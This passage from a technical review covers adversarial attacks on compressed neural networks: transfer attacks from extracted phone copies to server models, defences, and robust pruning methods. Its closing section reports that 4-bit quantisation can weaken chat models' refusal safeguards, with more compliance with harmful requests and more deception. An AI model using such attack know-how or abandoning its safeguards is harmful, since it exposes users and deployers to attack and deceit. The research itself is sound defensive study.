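A company may run a large classifier on its servers and ship a compressed copy in its phone app. An attacker can extract the copy's weights from the app but can only query the model on the server. Most of the experiments so far have measured whether the copy is easier to attack than the original. But an attacker could also use the copy to find adversarial examples that fool the original, even if the two are equally robust. In the extreme case, the copy is an exact duplicate, which is no easier to attack than the original, but every adversarial example that fools it also fools the original.

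The evidence is more consistent for this second risk than for the first. A copy made by 8-bit quantisation or moderate pruning usually exposes the original almost completely to transferred attacks, and a published original exposes its compressed copies in the same way.

### The Cambridge study

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, studied three scenarios at the University of Cambridge:

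- The attacker buys a product and attacks its compressed model directly.
- A firm compresses a public model for its product, and the attacker builds adversarial examples on the public model.
- The attacker extracts the compressed model from a product and uses it to attack the hidden original, and through it other products derived from that original.

In one of their examples of the third scenario, an intelligence agency buys a consumer security camera to learn how to defeat government cameras based on the same model.

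The researchers tested two small image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and classifies MNIST digits with 99.36% accuracy, and CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and reaches 85.93% on CIFAR-10. They pruned individual weights at a range of sparsities, up to networks with almost no weights left. Separately, they quantised weights and activations to various widths down to 4 bits. They then retrained each compressed network for at least 300 passes through the data.

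Two of the three attacks were many-step versions of FGSM. The third, DeepFool, moves an image just past the nearest class boundary. The researchers chose attacks that transfer relatively poorly so that the results would be a low estimate of transfer. As a control, they tested whether DeepFool examples transferred between two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Only 7% transferred for LeNet5, and 60% for CifarNet.

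Zhao and colleagues found that, at moderate sparsity, adversarial examples transferred in both directions between a pruned network and its original. At extreme sparsity, examples built on the pruned network stopped working on the original, but these pruned networks were also too inaccurate to deploy. Pruned networks resisted the original's examples slightly better around the sparsity at which they stopped overfitting. In their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues write that attacks from heavily pruned networks work on the original, which contradicts their results.

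Quantisation made almost no difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer generally became slightly weaker in both directions, which the researchers attribute mainly to clipping. A fixed-point number splits its bits between the whole part and the fraction. With fewer bits for the whole part, the maximum value the network can store is lower, and anything above it is reduced to that maximum. If the maximum is 1, activations of 1.5 and 3 both become 1, so an attack on the original that works by pushing an activation from 1.5 to 3 does nothing to the clipped network. Attacks built on the clipped network may transfer less well to the original because several weights can be clipped to the same maximum and look equally important, although one of them matters far more in the original.

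This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate clipping. The 4-bit networks had one bit for the whole part and three for the fraction, while the 8-bit networks had two and six, so the 4-bit networks had both more clipping and coarser rounding. Only about a tenth of the weights in the 4-bit CifarNet were above zero, which suggests that rounding had set many small weights to zero, much as pruning does. Gradient masking is another possible explanation. An example built on a 4-bit network may fail on the original because the attack produced a poor example, and DeepFool performed poorly even when the researchers applied it directly to quantised networks.

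Later work suggests that low precision does little to stop attacks from transferring. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses (2025)* tested adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by any amount. Patches built on a 32-bit network succeeded more than 70% of the time on 2-bit networks, including networks of other designs. *TREND (2020)* reduced transfer much more by rounding the input image to one or two bits, a defence that does not shrink the network.

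### Why shared weights lead to shared weaknesses

The three-neuron layer from the pruning example shows why attacks still work after compression. Its first neuron has weights of 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. An attacker who shifts each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the neuron's output by 0.0145. Pruning leaves only the weights 0.9 and 0.4, and the same attack raises the pruned neuron's output by 0.013, the largest increase possible with shifts of this size.

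In the other direction, an attacker who sees only the pruned neuron doesn't know which way to shift the second and fourth inputs. Shifting the other two still raises the original's output by 0.013, or 90% of the maximum. The same kind of attack reaches 97% of the maximum for the four weights in the 4-bit rounding example. Pruning and rounding mostly discard small weights, which contribute little to an attack.

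In a whole network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role of the weights. If the gradients of two networks point in similar directions, an attack on one is also a good attack on the other. Retraining after compression can make the gradients point in different directions, and extreme pruning changes the functions of the remaining weights. Transfer also depends on the class boundaries. Adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, so a small shift in a boundary leaves most of a region misclassified. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where even a small shift can undo the attack, while PGD often goes further.

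Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured direct attacks, transfer and gradients in the same experiment. They studied two small networks that guess from a person's brain signals which of four movements the person is imagining. Their measure of transfer compares the damage from transferred examples with the damage from examples built on the target itself:

$$T = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{transfer}}{A_{clean} - A_{direct}},$$

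where each *A* is the target's accuracy. If direct PGD lowers accuracy from 90% to 10% and transferred examples lower it to 30%, *T* is 60/80, or 0.75. The last column below gives the cosine similarity between the gradients of the copy and the original, which is 1 when they point the same way.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under direct PGD | *T*, original to copy | *T*, copy to original | Gradient similarity |
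|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, original | 57.4% | 22.8% | | | |
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, original | 57.7% | 42.4% | | | |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 57.5% | 42.1% | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit | 57.6% | 42.1% | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Pruned networks were about as easy to attack directly as their originals, but attacks transferred slightly less well between the two for all nine people in the dataset. The 8-bit copies performed almost the same as their originals on both direct and transferred attacks. The ShallowConvNet results are better evidence on direct attacks, because EEGNet's accuracy under attack was already below random guessing (25%) and could not fall much further. Gradient similarity correlated with transfer across compression methods but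 not consistently from person to person, so Rehman and Shafique don't treat it as proof of what causes transfer.

### What a phone copy is worth to an attacker

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) gives the most direct answer to the phone-and-server question. The attacker can send the server up to 4,000 queries per image and read the class probabilities it returns. The attack uses these probabilities to estimate the server model's gradient, with the phone model's gradient as a first guess. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 server model on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The *T* column uses the formula above and involves no queries.

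| What the attacker holds | *T* under PGD | Average queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | | 3,047 | 28% |
| The server model itself | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| 8-bit copy | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Copy with about half its weights pruned | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| ResNet-18 distilled from the server model | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| ResNet-50 trained separately | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| MobileNetV2, small by design | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
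| SqueezeNet, small by design | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |

For this attacker, the quantised or pruned copy is as useful as the server model. The separately trained ResNet-50 is the fair baseline, because an attacker with similar training data could produce one without the company's help. Compared with that baseline, the two small-by-design models give the attacker little or no extra advantage, but they take more work to develop because they have to be trained from scratch.

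Further training also does not reliably stop attacks from transferring between models with a shared origin. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the server model for 200 passes through the data. Transfer under FGSM fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but under PGD it stayed near 1.

The researchers then tried two commercial services that produce a server model and a matching device model. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the two models were functionally identical, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the device model gave no advantage in the query attack. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the researchers could only approximate the device model's gradients. The server also accepted only whole-number pixel values, which can erase small changes.

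A low-precision model may even help an attacker fool unrelated models. *Quantization Aware Attack (2023)* found that adversarial examples built on a substitute model with very few bits transferred better to networks of other designs.

### Pruned networks that resist their original's examples

*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co and colleagues, 2020) tested universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that exploit directions shared by many images. It compared two ways of pruning a ResNet-18. Post-training pruning removes the least active 30% of neurons in one block of the trained network. Soft filter pruning repeatedly sets the weakest 10% of filters to zero during training, lets them grow back in the next round, and removes them only at the end.

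On CIFAR-10, attacks built on the copies compressed after training damaged the original network as much as attacks built on the original. Attacks built on the soft-pruned network, which was pruned during training, did about half as much damage, and that network also resisted attacks built on all the others. Matachana and colleagues conclude that pruning during training leads a network to learn different features.

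Separate training, rather than pruning, may explain much of this incomplete transfer. In the controls from the Cambridge study and Hong and colleagues' experiment, attacks also transferred only partly between two unpruned networks of the same design. The 2020 study had no such control. Soft pruning also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to 79.5%.

The same study found a sign of gradient masking in networks quantised to 2–4 bits. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on these networks made them misclassify 54% to 63% of images, while attacks transferred from the original network or its post-training copies made them misclassify at least 67%. On photographs of house numbers, quantisation made little difference.

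Greedy adversarial pruning removes the weights that help the attacker. In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) generated PGD examples and computed how fast the loss on them would rise as each weight increased. They removed the weights with the fastest rise, including many large ones that ordinary pruning would keep, then fine-tuned the network. They tested this on four network designs, keeping between 1/2 and 1/32 of the weights.

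Pruning that ranked weights across the whole network produced networks that classified the original's adversarial examples almost as well as clean images. These networks remained vulnerable to adversarial examples built on them, so the method changes which inputs fool the network but doesn't eliminate such inputs. It protects a pruned copy of a public model if the copy is kept secret, but not if an attacker can extract it from a phone.

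Even the protection against transfer may be overstated. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues chose the weights using adversarial versions of the training images and also built their test attacks from training images, so attacks built from new images might transfer better.

### Why the original's examples are a poor test of the copy

The 2023 benchmark by Vora et al. covered four architectures with 10% to 50% of their filters pruned, using only adversarial examples built on uncompressed networks. ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD was 7.8% before pruning and between 7.1% and 8.3% after one type of pruning.

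These figures reveal little about what a copy inherits, because the PGD budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. With that budget, adversarial examples generated on ResNet-50 also reduced the accuracy of three unrelated, unpruned architectures to between 8.6% and 12.5%, about the level of random guessing. Because every network failed, the test can't show whether pruned copies are especially exposed or whether pruning made them weaker.

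A compressed model can also have weaknesses that its original lacks. *Spear* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to produce small input changes that make a compressed model and its original disagree. These changes fooled the compressed models at least about as well as standard attacks did, but barely affected the originals. On an 8-bit object detector, with the largest changes allowed, Spear lowered average precision, a standard accuracy score, to 32.5, compared with 33.7 under PGD. The extra damage is small, but a developer who tests the compressed model only with adversarial examples made for the original would miss such attacks.

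### Making the copies less alike

Hong and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the phone model with a penalty on the similarity between its input gradients and the server model's. On a full-size ResNet-50, this cut the success rate of the query attack from 100% to 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. The altered gradients mislead the attack, so it does worse than an attacker with no model, who succeeds 28% of the time. A sensible attacker would then ignore the phone model, so 28% is the more realistic figure. The defence was much weaker on actual 8-bit copies, where the attack still succeeded on 74% of CIFAR-10 images and 97% of ImageNet images.

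In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give each device slightly different weights so that extracting the model from one phone does not expose every other phone with the same app. Their method adds random noise to the direction of each neuron's weight vector but keeps its length (norm) the same. On average, this stopped 68.68% of transferred attacks, compared with 22.32% for the best competing defence, and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. After further compression, such as quantisation, it stopped 59.63%.

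*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also rearranges the layers and that stopped 49.19% of attacks on average. The rearrangement is meant to prevent an attacker who collects models from several devices from working out the original weights statistically. For example, averaging many copies largely cancels out independent noise.

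## Pruning a network without losing its robustness

Adversarially trained networks have more robustness to lose than many of the pruned networks discussed so far, which had little because they were not trained against attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best methods remove 90% of an adversarially trained network's individual weights and lose at most about four points of robust accuracy. They choose which weights to remove based on the weights' effect on the loss under attack, and they remove a larger share from some layers than from others. Varying the share by layer accounts for much of the benefit, and simple rules can set each layer's share with little computation.

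### Why robustness seemed to need a large network

Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that small networks gained little from adversarial training, and they attributed this to the shape of the class boundary. To illustrate their argument with two input values, suppose class A has training examples at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and class B has one at (3, 1). The line x₁ − x₂ = 1 separates the classes as robustly as any straight line can, but an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can still push any of the three examples onto it.

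A boundary with one corner is much more robust than the straight line. If class B is the region where x₁ is above 1.5 and x₂ is below 2.5, the boundary withstands any perturbation budget below 1.5. The straight line needs only one neuron, but the corner needs at least two. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a robust boundary may need many more corners, and pruning removes the weights that form them.

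In *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues showed that small networks can be robust if they start out large. They multiplied the number of filters or neurons in every layer by a width factor, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. They then compared training a small network adversarially from scratch with pruning whole filters from a wider network, during adversarial training, until it reached the same size. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

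| Network | Final width | From scratch, clean / robust | Pruned from width 8, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.4% / 11.4% | 97.3% / 92.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.0% / 10.0% | 52.3% / 31.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 55.0% / 33.3% | 62.2% / 35.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.5% / 38.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 73.4% / 43.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.1% / 45.5% |

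In the first two rows, the networks trained from scratch learned nothing. A program that answered "1" for every MNIST image would also score 11.4%. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the pruned network is the same size and works well. Ye and colleagues suggest that adversarial training of a small network gets stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is too flat for the gradient to give a useful direction, and that extra weights help training get past it. They tried seven ways of setting the small MNIST network's initial weights. Only rare runs avoided this failure, and those still did much worse than the pruned network.

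The small networks also needed the large network's trained weights, not just its initial ones. When the researchers started MNIST networks of width 1 or 2 from a larger network's initial weights, training failed in six of seven cases.

Once a small network was big enough to train, pruning improved its robust accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.6 points. Capacity still limited robustness. The ResNet of width 16 reached 49.3%, but no network pruned to width 1 exceeded 38.0%, however wide the original was.

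### Learning which weights to keep

Ye and colleagues kept the filters or weights with the largest magnitudes, as most pruning methods do. This assumes that small weights matter little, but a weight that hardly affects clean accuracy may still matter under attack. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, therefore used the loss under attack to decide which weights to remove. HYDRA has four steps:

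1. Train the original network adversarially.
2. Give each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer.
3. Freeze the weights and learn the scores. For each batch of images, set all but the highest-scoring weights to zero (ignoring the scores' signs), attack this pruned network with PGD, and adjust the scores to lower the loss.
4. After 20 passes through the data, permanently remove the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tune the rest on adversarial examples.

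Keeping or removing a weight is a yes-or-no choice, so it has no useful gradient. HYDRA gets around this with the straight-through estimator, the same trick that attackers use on quantised networks. The gradient for the score s of a weight w is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}\, w,$$

where ŵ is the value that the network currently uses: w if the weight is in, and zero if it is out.

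Suppose a network can keep only one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and each weight's score starts equal to the weight. The network first keeps the 0.5. On the next batch, the slope of the loss is 0.2 for the first connection and −0.3 for the second, so strengthening the second connection would lower the loss. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives score gradients of 0.1 and −0.12. With a learning rate of 0.5, the scores become 0.45 and 0.46, and the network switches to the smaller weight. A removed weight can return like this at any point until the scores are final.

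The next table shows VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. The original network had a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.9%.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
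| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grew from about 2 points at 90% sparsity to almost 8 at 99%. The lead depends on the initial scores, since with random scores, robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was about 45%, worse than with magnitude pruning. HYDRA is therefore best understood as a correction to magnitude pruning. It gives large weights higher initial scores, then adjusts the scores where necessary to reduce the loss under attack.

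Choosing which weights to keep can give robustness to a network that had none. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 with ordinary training and 0% robust accuracy, and used learned scores to remove half its weights. Robust accuracy rose to 43.5% without any change to the remaining weights.

Gradual pruning is another way to limit the damage. Pedley and colleagues raised the sparsity of their robot controllers in many small steps, which they say lets performance decline more gently. But on ImageNet, HYDRA did better with a single pruning step than magnitude pruning did with 20, so the choice of which weights to prune mattered more than how gradually they were pruned.

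HYDRA also combines well with quantisation. Rounding the pruned networks to 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even at 99% sparsity. However, networks designed to be small have fewer weights to spare. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA left ResNet-18 with 41.6% robust accuracy but MobileNetV2 with only 26.4%.

### A different sparsity for each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, but the first layer of VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights, while some later layers have about 2.4 million. At 99% sparsity, this leaves 17 weights in the first layer and about 23,600 in each of those larger layers. Keeping 0.93% of just one large layer instead of 1% would free enough weights to keep the whole first layer. At 99.9% sparsity, one competing method left two weights in the first layer, and the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

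Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, developed HARP, which learns each layer's sparsity together with the importance scores. It minimises the loss under attack plus γ times a penalty on size:

$$L_{size} = \max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right\}.$$

If the developer allows 1% of the weights and the network still keeps 3%, the penalty is 2. The penalty falls to zero at the target, so pruning further does not reduce it. Because it counts weights across the whole network, training can still prune some layers much more than others. To stop any layer from disappearing, HARP sets a minimum share of weights for each layer, equal to a tenth of the overall target. It also starts with a small γ to prioritize robustness, then raises γ in steps until the network is small enough.

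Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two components separately. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, for networks trained with PGD.

| What the method learns | ResNet-18, 99% sparsity | VGG-16, 99% | ResNet-18, 99.9% | VGG-16, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 43.7% | 39.8% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| Layer sparsities only | 46.6% | 46.7% | 27.5% | 28.0% |
| Both (HARP) | 50.4% | 48.7% | 39.4% | 37.4% |

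At 99% sparsity, learning how much to remove from each layer helped more than learning which weights to remove. The reverse was true at 99.9%, probably because so few weights remain that each choice matters more.

LAMP, a fixed rule, can get most of the same benefit without learning the layer sparsities. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large, then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. In a layer with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 1 and 0.1. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, which protects small layers from being emptied.

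When Zhao and Wressnegger gave HYDRA the layer sparsities chosen by LAMP, its robust accuracy at 99% sparsity rose from 45.8% to 50.1% for ResNet-18 and from 41.5% to 48.0% for VGG-16. Both results are within a point of HARP. However, LAMP's sparsities made HYDRA worse on ImageNet, so they are not a safe substitute everywhere.

### Retesting the methods with AutoAttack

Most of these figures come from PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. The survey and benchmark *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) retested published methods with AutoAttack and found that their PGD figures overstated robust accuracy by about 2 to 6 points. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255.

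| Method | Original | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 38.80% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 36.98% |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69% | 30.04% |

These results confirm how much the distribution of sparsity across layers matters. Adding LAMP to plain magnitude pruning gained 2.5 points at 90% sparsity and 6.9 at 99%, closing more than two-thirds of the gap to HYDRA without learning any scores. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably start with this combination.

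The table shows less clearly how much robustness networks lose through pruning. HARP lost about four points at both sparsities. That is odd if the loss comes from having fewer weights, because the second network has a tenth as many as the first. The way the original network was trained may explain part of the loss. Zhao and Wressnegger used three kinds of adversarial training, two of which, TRADES and MART, also penalise differences between the predictions for an unaltered image and its adversarial version. The next table gives their AutoAttack results for HARP on the same kind of network.

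| Training | Original | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.30% | 45.58% | 34.32% |
| TRADES | 49.48% | 45.53% | 32.32% |
| MART | 46.39% | 44.89% | 34.95% |

After pruning to 99% sparsity, all three networks had robust accuracy near 45%, regardless of how robust they were before. Pruning did not lower robust accuracy for the network trained with PGD. It lowered it by four points for the network trained with TRADES, which was more robust to begin with, so starting from the more robust network led to a larger loss but not a worse final result.

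*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a newer evaluation co-written by both of HARP's developers, reports different results again. It used TRADES for training, pruning and fine-tuning, and its HARP networks kept 49.47% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity and 42.24% at 99%. If the unpruned network was about as robust as the earlier TRADES network, pruning 90% of the weights barely reduced robustness, while pruning 99% reduced it by about seven points. That pattern makes more sense than an equal loss at both sparsities. The results varied by only a few tenths of a point between repeated runs, so differences in training probably explain the disagreement with the benchmark.

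The same experiments compare HARP with HYDRA more fairly, because both methods used the same training. HARP led by 2.7 points at 90% sparsity and 6.1 at 99%. In a Wide ResNet, its lead was only 0.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

### How a weak test changes the ranking

PGD overstates the robustness of some networks more than others, so it can distort comparisons between them. Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP with Bayesian connectivity sampling (BCS-P), which trains a sparse network from the start. On photographs of house numbers, with TRADES training and 99% sparsity, the two attacks lead to opposite conclusions about ResNet-18.

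| Network | Ten-step PGD | Self-adjusting PGD | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 45.6% | 42.1% |
| HARP | 57.8% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| BCS-P | 50.7% | 45.9% | 43.2% |

HARP lost no robustness under ordinary PGD and clearly beat its competitor, but under AutoAttack it lost almost six points and came last. Much of its apparent robustness disappeared once PGD could adjust its step size and take more steps, and the other attacks in AutoAttack's ensemble removed another seven points. The discrepancy is unusually large, but a developer who tested only with ordinary PGD would not have detected it.

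The problem also affects research on pruning without adversarial training. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed two studies that found pruning made ordinary networks more robust. Neither study used PGD or the stronger AutoAttack. Some researchers still rely on weak tests. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) measures the robustness of pruned networks only with FGSM and PGD.

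Rankings also change with the perturbation budget, as *Adversarial Pruning* points out. A robust accuracy figure applies to a single budget. Accuracy falls from its clean value as the budget grows, and the curves of two networks can cross. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with MART and pruned to 99% sparsity, HYDRA had 6.7 points more clean accuracy than BCS-P, but BCS-P was 1.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. The better choice depends on how large a change the developer expects an attacker to make.

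### Making the choice of weights more stable

When a pruning method ranks weights by importance scores and many scores near the cut-off are almost equal, a tiny change in the scores can replace many of the weights that the network keeps. Piras and colleagues tried to make this choice more stable with a method called S2AP. Before each update, S2AP shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss under attack, calculates the update at the shifted scores, then removes the shift. The limit on the shift is between 0.1% and 0.75% of the size of a layer's scores. Training therefore favours scores that still work after a small disturbance.

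On CIFAR-10, S2AP improved HARP's robust accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points across three networks and four sparsities. On images of house numbers, the results ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 5, although Piras and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

Fine-tuning also hides much of the difference between a good and a bad choice of weights. In a VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.2% to 36.4%. After fine-tuning, HARP scored 41.4% without S2AP and 42.0% with it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of weights, because S2AP also uses a different fine-tuning method, which applies the same kind of disturbance to the weights.

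### Structured pruning and harder tasks

The most favourable results all come from unstructured pruning. Structured pruning, which speeds up a network on any chip, reduces robustness more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of a VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA. When they used HYDRA to remove 90% of its individual weights instead, its robust accuracy was 49.5%. Ye and colleagues also found that filter pruning preserved the least robustness of the three kinds of pruning they tried.

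In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) found that removing filters also lowers clean accuracy more than removing individual weights does, in networks without adversarial training. They pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten categories by a factor of 64. Removing the smallest weights left 82.4% clean accuracy, while removing the weakest filters left 37.9%. A developer who needs a faster network on ordinary hardware should therefore not rely on the results above for 90% or 99% sparsity.

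Those results also depend on the task. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the networks used for it have many more weights than they need. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, pruning a ResNet-50 with HARP reduced its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.8% to 22.6% at 90% sparsity and to 11.2% at 99%. Clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 55.2% and then 34.6%. HARP did better than HYDRA, which kept 19.9% and 10.1% robust accuracy at the same sparsities, but both methods seriously damaged the network when they removed 99% of its weights.

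## Quantised language models and their safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. An image classifier fails by giving a wrong label, but a chat model can also fail by answering a request it should refuse. Quantisation can cause this failure without an attacker altering the input, because rounding the weights can change the model's reply to the same prompt. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated. A third party often makes the copy with a single command, and most people check only that it is still capable.

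The main measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A low rate is not enough on its own, since a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, scores zero.

### Two Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two open chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have about 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. They compared the 16-bit originals with 8-bit copies, plain 4-bit copies and copies made with AWQ, which usually also stores weights in 4 bits but uses sample data to decide how to round them. They use the term "jagged robustness" to mean that abilities and safeguards degrade unevenly.

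The multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers. In the free-answer tests, the model wrote a reply and a second language model judged it. SORRY-Bench contains dangerous, illegal or inappropriate requests, and DeceptionBench measures how often a model goes along with deceptive ones. InFoBench and WildChat measure how well a model handles harmless requests. The table gives the free-answer results for Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts per test.

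| Test | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | 4 bits | Change at 4 bits, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, complied | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% | +4.3 (−1.6 to +10.3) |
| DeceptionBench, deceived | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% | +11.0 (+3.1 to +18.9) |
| InFoBench, followed instructions | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% | −1.0 (−7.0 to +5.0) |
| WildChat, succeeded | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% | −8.3 (−16.1 to −0.6) |

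Agnihotri and colleagues give no intervals. Those in the table come from the usual standard error for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on *n* prompts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for SORRY-Bench is 3.05 points, so the rise of 4.33 points is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. For DeceptionBench, the standard error is 4.05 points, and the rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors. Only the deception result is therefore well above sampling error, but the table contains 12 comparisons with the original. Even if rounding had no effect, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of them differed by 2.7 standard errors or more.

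The formula treats the two sets of replies as independent. If both versions answered the same prompts, a better test would count the prompts on which the verdict changed in each direction, but the paper doesn't report these counts. On SORRY-Bench, compliant replies rose from 44 to 57. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if 13 verdicts changed, all towards compliance, but it would remain plausible if 37 changed towards compliance and 24 towards refusal.

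A second run in the same paper gives better evidence that compliance rose. It used 426 SORRY-Bench prompts and a judge model trained for that benchmark. The original model complied with 35.92% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 44.13%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Both rates are more than twice as high as in the first run. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to the different judge, so a compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

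The multiple-choice tests showed no clear difference between the decline in safety and the decline in general ability. At 4 bits, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on ethics questions and 4.4 points on general knowledge, and barely changed on questions about common misconceptions. Such tests may not detect a loss of refusals. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version deliberately altered to stop it refusing. Both scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, but human experts rated 91% of the first model's written answers safe and only 59% of the second's.

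Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that rounding does more damage where a task is subtle or vague, as in DeceptionBench and WildChat. Their results on the four free-answer tests fit this, but they ran each test only once, on one family of models. They also found that some inputs make the quantised copy comply while the original refuses.

### Compliance or gibberish

The smaller model seems to show a much larger effect. On 450 SORRY-Bench requests, Qwen3-1.7B complied with 56.67% at 16 bits and 77.56% at 4 bits. But rounding also damaged its ability to write. The 4-bit copy solved 9% of a set of programming problems, down from 41%, and many of its replies repeated the same text in loops.

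The researchers counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. By this measure, 3.11% of the original model's replies were incoherent, compared with 42% of the 4-bit copy's. An incoherent reply may give no help, even though it is not a refusal.

The published percentages limit how much of the rise in compliance can come from coherent replies. The judge marked 349 of the 4-bit copy's 450 replies as compliant, and 189 were incoherent, so at least 88 were both. That leaves between 160 and 261 replies that were coherent and compliant, or 36% to 58% of all requests. The same calculation for the original gives 54% to 57%. Quantisation may therefore have made coherent harmful answers much rarer, or up to four points more common. Among coherent replies alone, the compliance rate rose by at least about three points, so quantisation may have weakened the safeguards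 as well as reducing coherence. A repetitive reply can also contain harmful content.

Kharinaev and colleagues asked their experts to put gibberish in a separate category. When they quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits with one method, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 percentage points, while unsafe answers rose by 6.1 points and gibberish by 5.6. A test with only safe and unsafe categories could have shown nearly twice the increase in unsafe answers.

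### Code models and reworded prompts

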